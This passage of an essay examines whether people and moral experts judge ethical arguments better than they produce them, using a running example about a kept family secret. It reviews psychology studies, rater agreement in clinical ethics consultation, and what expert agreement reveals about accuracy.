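On a third view, moral truth depends on our reflective attitudes. What Daniel ought to do might simply be whatever his own considered view favors. The weights would then be right or wrong depending on whether they match that view. His judgment today would be a forecast of his considered view, which he can test. He can write down his verdict, talk to people who grew up without knowing about a brother or sister, wait a month, and see whether he still agrees with himself. Ethics would resemble the fields in which feedback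 is merely delayed. Judging could also be easier than producing, since an offered answer may fit attitudes that Daniel has but has never put into words.

However, Rawls acknowledged that the conclusion a person reaches can depend on the course of their reflection. If Daniel would favor silence after hearing the arguments in one order and telling after hearing them in another, his considered view doesn't settle which adviser was right.

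An adviser can also influence the reflection meant to test the advice. If an eloquent enough adviser could lead Daniel to endorse either verdict, his endorsement would be weak evidence for either. The view therefore needs a distinction between helping people reflect and manipulating them. Carlsmith names manipulation as a concept that advanced AI systems will have to apply, in ways we would endorse, even to situations we can't understand. What counts as manipulation is partly a moral question, so a judge would need some of the moral judgment that the reflection was meant to test.

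Finally, someone has to decide whose attitudes count. Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He doubts that our existing moral practices extend to this question in a single correct way, and thinks different people might extend them differently even after careful thought. If each person's own attitudes settle what is right for them, Daniel could be right to keep the secret while his cousin, in the same position, would be right to tell. A judge who is very good at predicting what she would endorse may then be bad at judging answers meant for someone else.

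## Are people better at judging moral arguments than at making them?

Reasons improve a verdict only if the person who hears them can tell good ones from bad ones. People are often poor at this when the reasons are their own, but the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that they do much better with other people's. On their theory, people reason mainly to argue with one another. A speaker loses little by opening with a weak argument, because he can improve it if the listener objects. The listener has more to lose, since a bad argument could leave her with a false belief. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be lazy when producing arguments and careful when judging other people's.

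Mercier and Sperber expect people to be better at judging arguments than at making them in ethics too. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason*, they use Thomas Jefferson as an example of how a brilliant reasoner can convince himself of what suits him. Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, yet he kept nearly two hundred slaves and easily found reasons against emancipation. But they think people can recognise a strong moral argument when somebody else makes it.

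They also predict that a judge who puts in the same effort will judge an argument the same way whoever offers it, just as mathematicians find a proof equally convincing whether a good or a bad person wrote it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source didn't seem to affect their evaluations. If that is right, reasons have an advantage over bare verdicts, because Ana can learn little from her brother's verdict alone unless she knows whether he has good moral judgment.

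### Rejecting your own argument

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory by having people judge their own arguments without knowing they were their own. In the first experiment, 237 Americans recruited online solved five short logic problems and explained their answers. A problem might describe a shop that sells apples, none of them organic, and ask what follows about the fruit in the shop. The correct answer is that some of the fruit isn't organic, though it is tempting to say that none of it is.

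The researchers then showed the participants each problem again, together with their earlier answer and an answer and argument from someone else, and let them change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as someone else's. They told people who had answered wrongly that they had given the right answer, and people who had answered correctly that they had given the most common wrong one.

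Afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed. The main analysis covers 108 people who hadn't, and 56% of them rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of arguments for wrong answers and 41% of arguments for right ones. Of the answers they accepted, 54% were right, compared with 41% of the answers they had originally produced.

So participants did better at judging than at producing, though by less than one might think from the 56%. Their final answers were right 62% of the time, up from 41% for their first answers, but the switch itself could account for most of that improvement. Everyone who had been wrong now believed they had given the right answer, so if all the participants had ignored the argument and kept the answer they thought was theirs, 59% would have been right. The difference between the 66% and the 41% is better evidence of careful judging.

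The second experiment tested whether people are equally careful while writing. Another 174 people first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer as they wrote. For one problem, the researchers later presented people's own arguments as someone else's. Those who didn't notice had changed 24% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones to that problem while writing, so writing an argument didn't make them more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. When they judged the same arguments as someone else's, they rejected 43% of the ones for right answers and 69% of the ones for wrong answers. Practice doesn't explain this well, because they had already taken a second look at the problem when they wrote the argument.

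Both experiments left out the people who spotted the trick. As Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out, these tended to be people who had done well on the logic problems, so some of the others may not have been paying much attention. More careful people might show a smaller gap, since they would catch more of their mistakes while writing.

It also matters that the participants were judging arguments for an answer they thought they disagreed with. Trouche and colleagues note that people examine an argument only superficially when they already accept its conclusion, whoever wrote it. If Daniel leans towards keeping Ruth's secret, he will probably examine the case for telling her daughters carefully, but he may accept a poor argument for silence.

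Even when people examine an argument carefully, they may not judge it fairly. Edwards and Smith (1996) found a good deal of evidence that people can't assess an argument's strength independently of what they already believe about its conclusion. In their own experiments, emotional conviction affected the size and form of this bias. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites several more studies in which people rated everyday arguments more highly when they agreed with the claims. The bias does limited damage in logic, because a hostile critic can't make a valid argument invalid. But a moral argument usually relies on a premise about how much some consideration matters, and a critic who dislikes the conclusion can simply deny that premise.

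### When one person can convince a group

In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Many choose E and 4. No letter behind the 4 could break the rule, but a vowel behind the 7 would, so the answer is E and 7. Only about 10% to 20% of people solve the puzzle alone, but David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that three-quarters of their groups solved it. Once one member sees why the 7 matters, the others can usually follow the explanation.

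Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", and it doesn't occur with every kind of question. Patrick Laughlin, a social psychologist who reviews decades of such experiments in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (2011), placed tasks on a scale by how easily someone can demonstrate that an answer is correct. At one end are "intellective" tasks such as algebra problems, where anyone who knows the rules can check a solution. At the other are "judgmental" tasks, such as choosing the best painting in an art show. No answer is correct beforehand, so a committee has to decide how much originality, technical difficulty and emotional force should count, and its decision establishes which painting is best.

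In 1986, Laughlin and Alan Ellis listed four conditions that have to hold before one member can demonstrate an answer to the rest:

1. The group agrees on a conceptual system for solving the problem, such as algebra.
2. It has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. The members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise the right solution when someone proposes it.
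4. The members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

Suppose Daniel puts his question to five friends, with the names changed, and one of them has the right answer. His friends only partly meet the first condition, because they all understand promises, privacy and harm but have no agreed method for weighing these against each other. Five strict utilitarians, who think only total well-being matters, would have such a method, but they would still have to convince everyone else to adopt it.

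The second condition is easy to meet for the facts, such as whether the cancer was hereditary. But the facts would be enough only if the friends had a system for turning them into a verdict.

The third condition, that people can recognise an answer they couldn't have produced, is more or less the ability in question. The friends can meet it when they are checking an answer for omissions and contradictions, but they share no rule for judging how much weight a promise to a dying person should have.

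Even when people have enough time and ability, they may lack motivation. In Niccum (2022), *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, the business researcher Nate Meikle says that people may want to please their boss more than they want the right answer. Similarly, someone who thinks Daniel should break his word may keep quiet to avoid seeming disloyal.

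Many moral questions therefore fall somewhere in the middle of Laughlin's scale, as scientific hypotheses do. Scientists can demonstrate that a hypothesis conflicts with the data, but if several hypotheses fit equally well, they have to use their judgment until more data arrives. Groups are probably good at rejecting moral answers with false premises or contradictions. But Laughlin's account gives no reason to expect them to have an advantage in choosing among the remaining answers, and more data may not help with that choice.

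### Moral arguments that changed minds

Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that ethics has no clear benchmark for whether an argument improved anyone's beliefs, so they look at children, on questions where adults agree. The psychologist Jean Piaget told children about John, who opens a door and accidentally smashes six cups that he couldn't have known were behind it, and David, who breaks one cup while trying to take sweets behind his mother's back. He then asked which boy was naughtier. When Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen repeated the experiment, most nine-year-olds said John. They then asked pairs of children who disagreed to talk it over, and the pairs were five times more likely to end up choosing David.

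This is fairly direct evidence that people can recognise a better moral answer, if adult consensus is the standard of correctness. Children who hadn't thought of intentions could apparently see that they mattered once another child brought them up. Some may have given in because the other child sounded surer, but that would have to happen very often to explain such a lopsided result. Still, this is an easy case, because John did nothing wrong and the children didn't have to weigh one consideration against another.

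The chapter's main historical example is the British campaign against the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson spent years collecting evidence about how traders treated slaves, and campaigners argued that slavery contradicted the Christian and British values their audience professed. The politician William Wilberforce took a premise from his opponents' favourite book, a history of Jamaica, which stated that slaves who did the least or easiest work had the most children. Wilberforce argued that, if this was true, less brutal owners would not need to import people. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807.

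Mercier and Sperber allow that economic and political factors helped, so nobody can say how much of the change the arguments caused. Most of the arguments they describe were about facts or consistency rather than how to weigh values. This suggests that when terrible moral mistakes depend on ignorance or contradiction, people can correct them without any special talent for weighing values.

### Can people tell a strong moral argument from a weak one?

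The psychologist Jonathan Haidt is much less hopeful about moral argument. He and his colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said this was wrong and gave nine reasons on average. The experimenter answered each one, for example by pointing out that the contraception ruled out children with genetic problems, but most people stuck to their verdict. Haidt concluded that intuition produces moral judgments and the reasons come afterwards.

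In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) used the same story to test whether people respond to better arguments when they have time to think. Everyone read an argument that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable. The strong version was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, so it is a poor guide when the couple can't conceive. The weak version was that their lovemaking added to the amount of love in the world. Some participants had to think for two minutes before they rated the behavior, while others rated it straight away. Those who had to wait found it more acceptable after the strong argument than after the weak one. Among those who didn't wait, the strength of the argument made little difference.

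Of the experiments with adults described here, this one comes closest to measuring whether people can recognise a better moral argument. Its result was encouraging, but it had only 142 participants, according to Sykora in *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*. A paper with almost the same title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), reports two larger replications with Czech students. The researchers preregistered both, committing to their method and analysis in advance. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made any difference. In the second, with 717, students responded slightly more to the strong argument, but extra time didn't increase the effect.

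In the original paper's other main experiment, people who had just worked through some trick questions gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. This result has held up no better. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the paper, at least one of which concerned this result. Even if it were reliable, it would be little evidence of good judging, since utilitarian answers aren't better by definition. A newer finding, which Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, has the same limitation. People who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences, which a utilitarian might well consider a change for the worse.

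The Czech results don't show that people can't tell good moral arguments from bad ones. The researchers decided which argument was strong, and it is strong only if you accept that Julie and Mark did no harm. In three studies, *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* found that participants tended not to believe this. Almost all of them had a reason for their verdict once the analysis accounted for their beliefs about harm and the moral standards they applied. Someone who thinks the relationship will probably end badly can understand the strong argument and still reject one of its premises.

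Mercier and Sperber offer another defence of people who won't change their minds. Sometimes an intuition is sound but hard to put into words, and sometimes people reasonably trust that an expert could answer an argument that they can't. Any good debater could mislead a person who changed her mind whenever she lost a debate. But a stubborn person with a bad intuition could offer the same defence.

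### Hearing the reasons and keeping the decision

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas. Participants then evaluated reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. Those who saw only opposing reasons changed their decision somewhat more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but the effect was consistently small. Whichever reasons they saw, most people kept their original choice, and that choice predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. They also rated reasons supporting their choice more highly than opposing ones.

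This mainly measures resistance to changing one's mind. Someone can recognise that an opposing reason is good and still think it doesn't outweigh the others. If she had already thought of it before she first chose, it gives her nothing new to change her mind. The ratings are ambiguous too. They may be a sign of motivated evaluation, as Stanley and colleagues interpret them, but a person who chose an option *because* she found the reasons for it better would also rate those reasons more highly. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need an independent way to tell which reasons were better.

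People also have social reasons to stick to their moral judgments. As *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* points out, nobody minds if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and approves of it on Tuesday will seem inconsistent unless she can explain why. A few sentences are also a weak test of whether arguments can change people's minds. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* tested brief arguments on nine issues, and the researchers didn't expect them to change anyone's moral opinions radically.

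Yet Rehren (2020) compared people's answers to dilemmas and moral questionnaires at different times, and found changes that couldn't easily be explained by people revising their judgments in light of reasons. This is a bigger problem for Mercier and Sperber than stubbornness is. If judgments drift for no particular reason, a judge might approve of an answer today and reject it next month without having learned anything.

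### Defending a view you didn't hold

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 passers-by in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a nine-point scale. Half rated general principles and half rated statements about current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read out some of their answers and explain them.

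The researchers used a trick clipboard to reverse two of the answers that each person discussed. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the board and exposed a reversed version underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be *forbidden* to monitor email now saw her own mark beside a statement that it should be *permitted* to.

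Participants corrected only 47% of the reversals, even counting those they mentioned after the researchers explained the trick. At least one reversed answer was accepted as their own by 69% of participants. The reversals they missed moved their opinion by an average of 4.4 points, so they hadn't been indifferent. They missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than others, although politically active participants noticed more of the reversals on current issues.

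Many then argued for the new position. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read the transcripts and agreed that 53% of the participants had at least once argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view.

This measures whether people recognize their own view, not whether they can pick the better of two answers. Participants never saw the original statement next to the reversed one. It was also reasonable for them to trust a mark they remembered making. Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that the participants had no real attitudes, and suggest that the apparent confusion may partly be a healthy openness on complicated questions.

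But the result suggests that people can't rely on their feelings to recognise right moral answers. Hall and colleagues observe that if people had reliable gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to them. The result also makes the judge's own considered view a less stable standard of correctness. If someone altered the verdict that Daniel wrote down, he might agree with the altered version a month later.

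The experiment also casts some doubt on the logic studies, which used the same kind of trick. Participants in those studies who rejected their own argument were keeping an answer they thought they had given, and the people in the park defended positions for much the same reason. The logic participants were at least more willing to abandon the answer they wrongly thought was theirs when the argument against it was valid. The survey provides no comparable evidence of good judgment, since it had no right answers and nobody presented an opposing argument.

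### What the optimist and the sceptic can each claim

An optimist can say that most of the discouraging experiments don't test whether people recognize better arguments. People may keep a decision because they had already considered the opposing reasons, or accept a doctored survey because they trust their own handwriting. When there is an agreed answer, as with the logic problems and the broken cups, people do respond to better arguments. They may well have the same ability in ethics, but researchers can't detect it without agreed answers to score against.

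The sceptic would answer that this is what one would expect if people can judge arguments only where they can check the answer. In the best attempt to find this ability in adults judging moral arguments, the effect disappeared in one larger sample and was tiny in another. The optimist's own experiments test either logic or a moral question whose answer is obvious to any adult. People also don't reliably notice when their moral position has turned into its opposite, which suggests they lack a fine sense of which position is right.

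The sceptic seems to have the stronger case on how much weight considerations deserve, since no experiment described here shows that people judge this well. The optimist's case is stronger on facts, omissions and contradictions. Neither side has an experiment in which the same people write moral answers and judge other people's, with both tasks scored by the same standard. Without one, even clear evidence that people judge moral arguments badly wouldn't rule out that they are worse at producing them.

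### Judging two options side by side

People's judgments can also depend on whether they see one option or two. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), Neeru Paharia, Karim Kassam, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman describe a drug company that makes very little money from a cancer drug it sells for $3 a pill. In one version, the company raises the price to $9. In the other, it sells the rights to a smaller company, which raises the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the company more harshly when it raised the price itself, but those who read both judged it more harshly for selling the rights.

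The comparison apparently made people notice something they had overlooked. Someone who reads only about the sale may see an ordinary business deal, but comparing it with the $9 pill makes it obvious that the deal left patients worse off. If so, a second option can help a judge the way hearing about the keys helped Ana.

The result may instead mean that seeing the options together made people pay too much attention to the prices. Two prices are easy to compare, but it is hard to say how much responsibility a company bears for what its buyer does next. Someone who thinks a seller is much less responsible than the company that sets the price could argue that the people who saw only one version were closer to the truth.

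Like the other experiments, this one has no way to settle which group judged better. It does show that comparing two answers directly and rating each one separately can lead to conflicting judgments. If Daniel rates two pieces of advice on different days, he may give the higher rating to the one he would have rejected if he had seen them together.

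## Do moral experts agree on which answers are better?

Two ethicists could disagree about whether Daniel should tell Ruth's daughters and still agree that one letter of advice to him is much better than another. Similarly, a philosophy tutor can give a top mark to an essay whose conclusion she thinks is false if it gets its facts right, deals with the strongest objections and argues carefully, even from a premise she rejects. A colleague who accepts the conclusion might give it the same mark.

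If experts agree about quality in this way, they could teach a student or an AI system a good deal about hard cases without agreeing on the verdicts. They would teach how to think a case through, and the student would still have to decide how much each consideration matters. Most research on moral experts, however, is about their verdicts.

### How often experts reach the same verdict

In October and November 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed the PhilPapers Survey, most of them working in English-speaking countries. One question was which general theory of ethics they accepted or leaned towards. Virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do, got 37%. Deontology, the view that some duties hold even when breaking them would have better results, got 32%, and consequentialism, the view that only results matter, got 31%. Some chose more than one theory, and no theory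 was the only choice of more than a quarter of respondents.

People with different moral theories can still agree about particular cases. Consequentialists and deontologists both think it is wrong to set fire to a cat. The table shows what the philosophers said about four harder questions. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same listed answer.

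| Question | Answers | Two philosophers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Is abortion in the first three months permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% | 68% |
| Should you divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five? | Yes 63%, no 13% | 42% |
| Should you push a man off a footbridge to save the five? | No 56%, yes 22% | 36% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, only products such as milk 27%, neither 18% | 33% |

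Philosophers disagree less about ethics as a whole than these figures suggest, since nobody surveys them on questions with obvious answers, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun. But people mostly want an expert's help with questions whose answers aren't obvious.

Disagreement also limits how many of the experts can be right. If exactly one of the three answers about eating animals is correct, at most 48% of these philosophers chose it. But there may be no single correct answer for everyone if moral truth depends on each person's own considered view.

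Doctors face moral questions at work and have to act on their answers. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) gave twelve physicians about 125 multiple-choice questions each. Three language models wrote the questions on topics from the American College of Physicians' ethics manual. The physicians agreed with one another only 55.9% of the time, although they rated the questions as moderately complex, between 2 and 3 on a five-point scale.

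One disputed question was about teenagers who ask a doctor for advice on sexual health. Some physicians would always keep this confidential, while others would make exceptions if the patient or someone else might be at risk. Presumably both groups know that confidentiality and safety matter, so this looks like another disagreement about how much weight to give each.

Doctors can agree much more on some sets of cases than on others. The 55.9% came from questions that the researchers had told the models to make ethically ambiguous. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, a panel of physicians considered 44 cases about patients' autonomy, including some about confidentiality and refusing treatment, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With two equally common answers,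 a kappa of 0.77 would correspond to giving the same answer about 88% of the time.

The philosophers and the doctors picked from a short list of verdicts rather than comparing two fully argued answers. With so few options, judging a verdict is hardly different from producing one. We can therefore infer from the figures how far these experts would agree when judging verdicts alone, but not whether they would agree about the quality of the reasons.

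### The same case in a different order

Experts' moral judgments can also depend on the order in which they read the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of moral cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which case came first. One pair resembled the trolley problems in which someone pushes a person off a footbridge or diverts the trolley with a switch. Of the philosophers who read the pushing case first, 73% rated the two actions as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who read the switch case first.

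The order then affected what philosophers said about a general principle. The doctrine of double effect is often taken to imply that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who had read the switch case first, 62% supported it, compared with only 46% of those who had read the pushing case first. They seem to have fitted the principle to the verdicts they had just given. This is worrying for reflective equilibrium, which also adjusts principles to fit judgments about cases, because if the judgments depend on something as trivial as the order of the cases, the principles can too.

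In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated a switch case and either a pushing case or one in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. To test whether reflection helped, they made half the participants wait at least 15 seconds before each answer and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

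On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people who read the boxcar case first rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average, while those who read it second rated it 4.2. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by psychologists' conventions. Order mattered less for the trapdoor (0.3 standard deviations) and the push (0.2). The share of people who gave pushing and diverting the same rating rose from 24% to 45% when the push came first. Philosophers were as susceptible to order as everyone else, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small advantage. Waiting and reflecting didn't reduce the effect either.

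Specialising in ethics did not reduce the effect of order either. Among professors who specialised in it, 26% rated their two cases the same when the switch case came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The gap was larger for the specialists, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Wording had an even larger effect than order. Participants read about a disaster that would kill, say, 800 people, and chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers took the gamble. When the same options described how many would die, 79% did. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

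Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood questioned what order effects show, pointing out that people may learn something from the first case that reasonably changes how they see the second. This is less plausible for specialists who have known both cases for years, but the cleanest test is what people say after reading both. On that test the evidence is mixed. In the follow-up, the order of the cases made no significant difference to philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which was 59% when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second.

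Regina Rini argued that a philosopher who already has a view about the trolley problem should remember it, so the participants who changed their answers may never have formed one. The follow-up therefore asked philosophers whether they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and double effect. Forty percent said they did, and order affected their answers as much as the others'. Rini replied that professionals may not like to call their opinions unstable, so their reports may not identify those whose views are settled. That seems right, but it makes choosing judges harder, because some philosophers are probably very consistent and we can't identify them by asking.

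The participants rated an action, which is close to producing a verdict about it. If a philosopher's view of the switch case depends on what she read a minute earlier, her opinion of someone else's verdict on that case probably does too. The experiments don't test whether she can tell a well-argued answer from a badly argued one.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, comes a little closer to judging, because participants rated a claim someone else had written. In one of its five scenarios, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises. One version of the claim added that this would result in the five being saved, and the other that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected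 lay people's ratings but not those of moral philosophers.

This is only slightly more encouraging than the earlier results. Across all five scenarios, wording affected both groups, and the effect was not significantly smaller for the philosophers. Whether options mentioned people saved or people dying influenced them as well. In a discussion of the study, one of its authors conceded that the shark result would not stay statistically significant after a correction for testing several effects, but would still bet on it holding up. Horvath and Wiegmann call the result cold comfort for defenders of expertise, because nobody can tell in advance which influences philosophers will resist. Someone who hires ethicists to score moral answers should therefore expect them to sometimes give different scores to answers that differ only in phrasing.

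Defenders can say that ethicists rarely judge a string of short cases with nothing to guide them. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys*, argues that skill with thought experiments involves considering scenarios in context, so it needn't show up in quick reactions to isolated ones. Philosophers may also have a different kind of advantage. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study in which Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than the comparison groups, which included schoolteachers. Perhaps their training helps them judge the quality of an answer more than it helps them reach a verdict.

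### Marking ethics advice

Hospitals have a practical reason to measure the quality of moral answers. Most hospitals in the United States offer ethics consultations, in which an ethicist or a committee advises staff, patients or families about a difficult case and writes up the advice. Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues, in *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, describe a method for rating these written records. Raters look at four elements. Suppose Ruth had told her secret to a doctor instead of Daniel, and the doctor asked for a consultation after her death. The elements might then look like this:

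1. The ethics question: may the doctor break a dead patient's confidence to warn her son?
2. The information specific to the consultation: what the genetic test showed, what exactly Ruth asked for, and whether anyone can reach the son.
3. The ethical analysis: how confidentiality, the risk to the son and the interests of the daughters bear on the question.
4. The conclusions or recommendations: what the doctor should do, and how.

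Raters judge the record as a whole on a four-level scale, from 1 ("poor") to 4 ("strong"), rather than adding up separate marks. Levels 3 and 4 count as acceptable, and levels 1 and 2 as unacceptable.

Raters can judge much of a record without agreeing on the verdict. A rater can see that a record never states the question, or that nobody found out the test result, whatever she thinks the doctor should do. In principle, a record that recommends warning the son and one that recommends silence could both be strong. The analysis is harder to rate without taking sides, because a rater who thinks confidentiality matters enormously may consider a record badly argued if it gives confidentiality two sentences.

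In *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Magnus describes the reliability between raters on the four-level scale as poor, at 43%. It was 74% when raters only had to say whether a consultation passed. Some of that improvement may come simply from having fewer categories, because two raters who give a record a three and a four disagree about its level but agree that it passes.

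The developers then trained 28 ethics consultants in a six-session online course, described in *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation* (Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues, 2018). In each session, the consultants and their teachers reviewed, rated and discussed one or two records. Experts had already scored every record, and the aim was for each consultant to match at least 80% of these scores.

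The consultants improved with practice at all four levels, but only a minority reached 80%. They were better at telling acceptable records from unacceptable ones than at giving the exact score, and they were most accurate about records the experts had rated strong or poor. Again, part of this comes from the scale. An exact score also puts the record on the right side of the pass mark, and a rater who tends to be one level off can mistake a two for a one or a three, but a four only for a three. Still, we would expect this pattern if experts share a rough sense of quality that lets them pick out very good and very bad answers.

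Six sessions isn't much, and Pearlman and colleagues suggest that a longer or different course might work better. If it did, the consultants would have learned to agree with the experts who set the scores, but no test showed that a record scored four led to better decisions than one scored two. Magnus calls for research on how the scores relate to other outcomes and asks whether the written record is a valid way to assess a consultation.

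Other tools have the same limitation. Loyola University Chicago's *Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) Scoring Rubric* teaches people to rate consultants in filmed role-plays, and the experts who designed it agreed among themselves on what counts as doing each thing properly. The scoring guides that philosophers write for language models also depend on the philosophers' own judgment.

Another group of experts might have set different scores. In *On What Grounds*, Turner, Brummett and Salter (2025) asked 95 people who do or teach ethics consultation which books, articles, laws and policies they rely on. They named 451 references, 315 of them distinct, with little overlap even among people writing about the same topic. This may only be because a topic such as informed consent has many good books. The survey doesn't show whether people who rely on different sources give different advice,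 but it doesn't suggest that the profession has an agreed body of knowledge from which to write an answer key.

The course also doesn't show whether consultants judge advice better than they write it. This would be fairly easy to test. Each trainee could write up a few consultations as well as rate other people's, and the experts could score the write-ups on the same four levels.

### What 80% agreement can hide

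Suppose two ethicists sort 100 pieces of advice into good and bad, and agree about 80 of them. If each piece really is one or the other, exactly one ethicist is right in each of the 20 disputed cases. Suppose each is right about ten of those. Each ethicist's overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on how many of their 80 shared judgments are correct.

The rate at which two experts agree doesn't show how often they are right. Suppose they judge which of two answers is better in 100 cases, agree on 80, and are each right about half of the other 20. If they are right about all 80 cases where they agree, each is right 90% of the time. If they are right about only 40 of those, each is right half the time, which is no better than chance. If they are wrong about all 80, each is right 10% of the time.

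We could work out the experts' accuracy from how often they agree if we knew that they made their mistakes independently. Two judges who are each right with probability *p* would then both be right or both be wrong with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.8 when *p* is about 0.89 (or about 0.11, if they are much worse than guessing). But ethicists often read the same authors, study with the same teachers and grow up with similar moral views, so they probably share many of their mistakes. For example, two scholars in a slave-owning society might have agreed on almost every moral question and both been wrong about slavery.

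The same problem affects an answer key. Imagine that the experts who wrote one for 100 records are wrong about 30, and that a trainee disagrees with the key about 20. The trainee is right 90% of the time if all 20 are records the experts got wrong, but only 50% of the time if all 20 are records they got right. A colleague who matched the key perfectly would be right 70% of the time. So a poor judge could meet the target of 80% agreement, while a good one could miss it because she catches more of the experts' mistakes.

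If, however, being right means matching the consensus of the profession, the course measured accuracy directly. That standard might satisfy someone who doesn't believe in moral facts, or a hospital that mainly wants its consultations to meet professional standards. Anyone who thinks the whole profession could be mistaken will want more than agreement with it.

Soffer and colleagues also found that the three language models agreed 76.8% of the time when they answered one another's questions, far more often than the physicians did. The researchers suggest that this consistency could make models useful as consultants. The models' agreement could equally come from shared errors, since their developers trained them on much of the same kind of text. Soffer and colleagues themselves note that the principles the models cited most, such as autonomy and doing no harm, are the ones Western medical schools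 emphasise.

Low agreement is easier to interpret than high agreement because it limits how accurate the physicians can be. When two physicians choose different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The physicians disagreed on 44.1% of comparisons, so they must have been wrong at least 22% of the time on average, which puts their average accuracy at 78% or lower. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy.

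Consulting more experts helps only if their errors are reasonably independent. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) discusses the Condorcet jury theorem, which AI researchers have used to explain how a system can learn to outperform the people who label its training data. If each voter is right more than half the time and they err independently, a majority is right more often than a typical voter, and almost always right if there are enough voters. For example, a majority of eleven ethicists who are each right 70% of the time would be right about 92% of the time. But if all eleven make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. And if each is right less than half the time, as may happen on a question that most experts misunderstand, adding independent voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

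### Choosing an expert without being one

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they differed about what it consists of. Schuster and Kilov discuss Peter Singer's argument that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well, and has plenty of time to gather facts and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone who doesn't. This is plausible, but it doesn't help an outsider decide which of two such people to believe when they disagree.

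In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman popularized the problem of how a novice can choose between rival experts in any subject. He was moderately optimistic, and described five kinds of evidence a novice can use: how the experts answer each other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what their qualifications are, whether either has something to gain, and how often each has been right before.

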